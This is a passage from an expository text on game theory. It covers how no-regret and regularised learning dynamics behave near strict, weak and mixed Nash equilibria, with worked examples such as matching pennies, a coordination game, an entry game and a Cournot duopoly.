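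If a player's mixed strategy instead describes what the others believe that player will do, nobody has to randomise. Equilibrium requires only that every action the others consider possible be a best response to the player's own beliefs. Harsanyi's purification theorem shows how small private differences in taste can give rise to such beliefs. Without some such source, it is unclear why anyone would hold them. In the coordination game, if I know only that you are indifferent between A and B, I have no reason to give A a probability of 1/3 rather than 1/2.

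In Nash's "mass-action" interpretation, the members of large populations play the game repeatedly and learn from experience which actions give higher payoffs. A mixed strategy then gives the share of the population that uses each action. In the Hawk-Dove game, half the animals could always play Hawk and half always play Dove. Both types earn 1/2, so no animal gains by switching, and none has to keep the others indifferent. This does not explain why the shares would return to one half after a disturbance, which depends on how the players learn.

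### Follow the regularised leader

Much research on learning in games uses regret. A player's regret is the total payoff that the best single action would have earned against the opponents' actual play, minus what the player earned. A learning rule has *no regret* if the average regret per round falls to zero or below.

If all players use no-regret learning rules, the frequencies of the combinations they play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions under which no player could gain by committing to a single action in advance. This is a weak requirement. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the six combinations without a draw occur equally often. Each player averages 0 and would also average 0 with any fixed action, so nobody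 has regret. But when a player plays paper, the opponent plays rock or scissors equally often, so rock would have earned 1/2 on average. Finding out whether players learn a Nash equilibrium therefore requires following their strategies over time.

The best-known family of no-regret rules is called *follow the regularised leader*. Each player i keeps a score yᵢ(a) for every action a, which adds up the payoffs that a would have earned so far. The player then chooses the mixed strategy xᵢ that maximises

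yᵢ · xᵢ − h(xᵢ),

where h is a strictly convex penalty like those in the existence proofs. The "leader" is the action with the highest score, and the penalty stops the player from jumping to it at once. As the scores grow apart, the penalty matters less. With the logarithmic penalty, each action's probability is proportional to exp(yᵢ(a)). If there are two actions and time runs continuously, the probability p of the first then obeys

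d/dt log(p/(1 − p)) = payoff of the first action − payoff of the second.

An equilibrium x* is *stable* if play stays as close to x* as one likes, provided it starts close enough. It is *attracting* if play converges to x* from every starting point in some neighbourhood of x*. It is *asymptotically stable* if it is both stable and attracting.

Earlier work had shown that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under these rules. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, proved the converse, that every asymptotically stable equilibrium is strict, for continuous time and exact payoffs. They assumed that all equilibria are quasi-strict, as they are in almost all games.

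### Why a payoff gap attracts and a tie does not

Let p and q be the players' probabilities of A in the coordination game. With the logarithmic penalty, learning follows

d/dt log(p/(1 − p)) = 3q − 1 and d/dt log(q/(1 − q)) = 3p − 1.

If both probabilities start at 0.9, both right-hand sides are at least 1.7 from then on. The odds against B therefore grow exponentially, and after five units of time each player chooses B with a probability below 0.003 per cent. Near any strict equilibrium, the payoff gap likewise makes the equilibrium action's lead in score over every other action grow at a rate that stays above some positive number. If both probabilities instead start slightly above 1/3, they rise and play moves away from the mixed equilibrium.

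In matching pennies, the two right-hand sides are 4q − 2 and 2 − 4p. It follows that the product

p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)

never changes. If player 1 starts at 0.6 and player 2 at 0.5, player 1's probability of heads moves back and forth between 0.6 and 0.4 for ever. The equilibrium is stable but not attracting.

The general proof by Flokas and colleagues tracks scores instead of probabilities. The payoffs of player i's actions depend only on what the others do, so the rate at which i's scores change does not depend on i's own scores. By Liouville's theorem, such a motion preserves the volume of any set of starting scores, though the set may change shape. Only differences between a player's scores matter, and with these as coordinates, the strategies near an equilibrium that uses every action correspond to a region of finite volume. If the equilibrium were asymptotically stable, this region would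 have to contract to a point, which is impossible because its volume is preserved. The argument does not apply to a strict equilibrium because the score differences there go to infinity. For an equilibrium that uses only some of the actions, the proof applies the same argument to the smaller game that contains just those actions.

Play can still converge to a weak equilibrium under the theorem. In the entry game, suppose the newcomer initially enters with probability 0.1 and the incumbent plans to fight with probability 0.9. Entry then looks unprofitable, so its probability falls to zero. The incumbent gains too little experience of entry to abandon the threat, and its probability of fighting settles at about 0.885. Slightly different starting points lead to slightly different final probabilities, so none of these equilibria is attracting.

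### Noisy payoffs

Real players learn in separate rounds and rarely observe exact expected payoffs. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) therefore lets each player update the scores from noisy estimates, in steps that shrink over time. The results also apply when players see only the payoff of the action they chose. Such a player can estimate the payoff of the chosen action by dividing the observed payoff by the probability of choosing that action, and set the estimates for the other actions to zero. These estimates are correct on average. The player also has to try every action occasionally.

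When observations are noisy, no equilibrium can attract play with certainty, because a run of misleading observations can always carry play away. Giannou and colleagues therefore require that, for any probability below 1, play that starts close enough to the equilibrium stays close and converges to it with at least that probability. In almost all games, an equilibrium meets this requirement exactly when it is strict, even if players see only their own payoffs. Near a strict equilibrium, each player's equilibrium action earns more than the alternatives, and this difference adds up over the rounds until it outweighs the accumulated errors.

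At a mixed equilibrium, two actions have the same *expected* payoff but usually different payoffs in any single round. Suppose a player in matching pennies sees after a round that one action would have earned 1 and the other −1. With a step size of 0.1 and the logarithmic penalty, a player who showed heads half the time will now show it about 55 or 45 per cent of the time. Play therefore cannot stay within one percentage point of the equilibrium, however close it starts. This argument covers only a single step, so it does not establish how far play eventually strays.

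Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, study learning in continuous time when random shocks to the scores never die down. A player can keep mixing substantially only while the scores stay within a limited distance of one another, and persistent shocks eventually push them apart. In every game and at every noise level, each player therefore comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy in finite time, but may later move away from it. In matching pennies, play circles at a fixed distance from the equilibrium without noise, but drifts outwards on average with it.

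For a range of penalties that includes the logarithmic one, Cauvin and colleagues again find that the strict equilibria are exactly the stable and attracting ones in this probabilistic sense. They also prove that play can converge only to a *pure* Nash equilibrium, so in a game without one it never converges. This rules out the mixed threats in the entry game as limits, but not weak pure equilibria. In their noiseless version of that game, about half of all starting points lead to equilibria that are not pure, but under persistent noise none do.

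Learning can also converge to a set of profiles without converging to a single strategy. Cauvin and colleagues consider the set of all profiles that use only certain given actions. They show that this set is stable and attracting exactly when, at every profile in it, switching to any other action would lower a player's payoff. Basu and Weibull's three-by-three game has a strict equilibrium at (T,L) and a block {M, B} × {C, R} where, at every pure profile, one of the players gains by switching. The block meets this condition, so play that starts near it will probably approach it, even though the only equilibrium inside is weak.

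These results depend on how the noise enters. In an older model by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, people imitate one another and the shocks act directly on the shares of the population. Every pure profile of every game becomes stable in that model if the noise is strong enough, whether or not the profile is an equilibrium.

### A strict equilibrium need not attract every start

Asymptotic stability concerns only starting points near the equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma the strict equilibrium attracts play from everywhere, but even a game's only strict equilibrium may fail to do so. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, prove this with an extended version of matching pennies. With one choice of their parameters, it has these payoffs:

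| | S | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S** | 1, 1 | −2, −1 | −2, −1 |
| **Heads** | −1, −2 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, −2 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

(S,S) is the only strict equilibrium. In another equilibrium, both players avoid S and choose Heads or Tails with equal probability. The learning rule is projected gradient ascent in continuous time, which shifts probability towards actions that pay more than average while keeping the probabilities valid. If one player chooses S with probability x, S pays the other 3x − 2, while Heads and Tails pay −x on average. S therefore pays less than that average when x is below 1/2. If both players start by choosing S with probability below 1/2, neither ever raises that probability, and play never reaches (S,S). Raising the payoff at (S,S) from 1 to 10 lowers this threshold only to about 0.15.

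Whether the theorem applies also depends on which actions the model allows. Bichler and colleagues consider a Cournot duopoly with price 1 − (q₁ + q₂)/2 and no costs. If the firms can choose any quantities between 0 and 1, the only equilibrium is (2/3, 2/3). It is strict, and gradient learning converges to it from every starting point. If quantities must be multiples of 1/7, there are three pure equilibria, (4/7, 5/7), (5/7, 4/7) and (5/7, 5/7). All three are weak, because a firm whose rival produces 5/7 earns 10/49 from either 4/7 or 5/7. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that play will settle at any of them. Bichler and colleagues suggest studying convergence to the set of all three instead.

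### Mixed equilibria that players can learn

Matching pennies has an equilibrium that is stable but not attracting. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* identifies a class of mixed equilibria with this weaker kind of stability and finds a learning process that approaches them.

The definition uses the matrix J, which describes how a change in each player's strategy affects the other players' payoff gradients. The diagonal blocks of J are zero because the payoffs of a player's actions do not depend on that player's own probabilities. An equilibrium is *uniformly stable* if all eigenvalues of J are purely imaginary and remain so after any positive-definite rescaling of each player's own directions. Play near the equilibrium then circles, to a first approximation. Circling is the only stable possibility because the eigenvalues always add up to zero, so if one direction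 contracts, another must expand.

For a mixed equilibrium of a two-by-two game, J has just two nonzero entries, and the equilibrium is uniformly stable exactly when their signs differ. The entries are 4 and −4 in matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other to mismatch. In the coordination game both are 3, so its mixed equilibrium is not uniformly stable.

In the learning process, players do not add up scores. Each round they move a fraction η of the way towards their best response in a game with a penalty of weight β. The paper's results are as follows:

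- If a game has a single equilibrium, and this equilibrium uses every action and lies in a region where the condition holds throughout, the process converges from nearby starting points to the equilibrium of the penalised game, provided η is small enough. This works for any suitable penalty. As β falls to zero, the penalised equilibrium approaches the original one.
- If the condition fails at an equilibrium that uses every action, there is a penalty for which the process is unstable near it at every η, once β is small.

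The first result extends to quasi-strict equilibria with unused actions, under further conditions on the penalty, by testing the smaller game without those actions.

With the logarithmic penalty, the process converges near the equilibrium of matching pennies if

η < 2β²/(1 + β²).

For β = 0.1, players may therefore move at most about 2 per cent of the way in each round. In the coordination game with the same β, a small joint deviation from the mixed equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1 + 5.4η per round, so no step size η makes that equilibrium stable.

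Convergence to a mixed equilibrium does not contradict the earlier theorems, because the penalty's weight stays constant here. As in the existence proof, the penalty makes every best response unique, so the mixed equilibrium is strict in the penalised game. The coordination game's mixed equilibrium is also strict in its penalised game, but this process moves away from it. Strictness and asymptotic stability are therefore no longer equivalent in the penalised games.

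The equilibria in the first result also have an economic property. If we ignore the part of each player's payoff that depends only on what the others do, no small joint change of strategy can make every player better off. The coordination game's mixed equilibrium lacks this property, since both players gain by moving towards A together. Every strict equilibrium has it, because each player's equilibrium action is still the only best response after a small joint change. In the prisoner's dilemma, both suspects would gain if both became slightly more likely to stay quiet, but that gain comes entirely from the part of the payoffs that we ignore.

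### From learning to reasons

Giannou and colleagues see their theorem as support for the older arguments against mixed equilibria. Step 3 of the self-enforcement argument is largely right for players who follow these rules, because indifference does not keep them at their equilibrium strategies, and when one player drifts away, the others' incentives change.

But the players in these theorems respond to accumulated payoffs, without reasoning about what their opponents want or will do next, unlike someone who understands matching pennies and plays it once. Learners who circle around the equilibrium are not choosing better than this person. A learner who currently shows heads 60 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.2 to an opponent who notices. The even mixture is the only strategy that guarantees against an average loss, even if learning never reaches it.

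Convergence to a strict equilibrium also does not show that the players had good reason to end up there. In the coordination game, learners who start near (B,B) stay there, although both would prefer (A,A). Nash's argument assumes that every game has a single rational prediction. The only equilibrium of matching pennies is weak, so anyone who insists on strict incentives has to give up this assumption.
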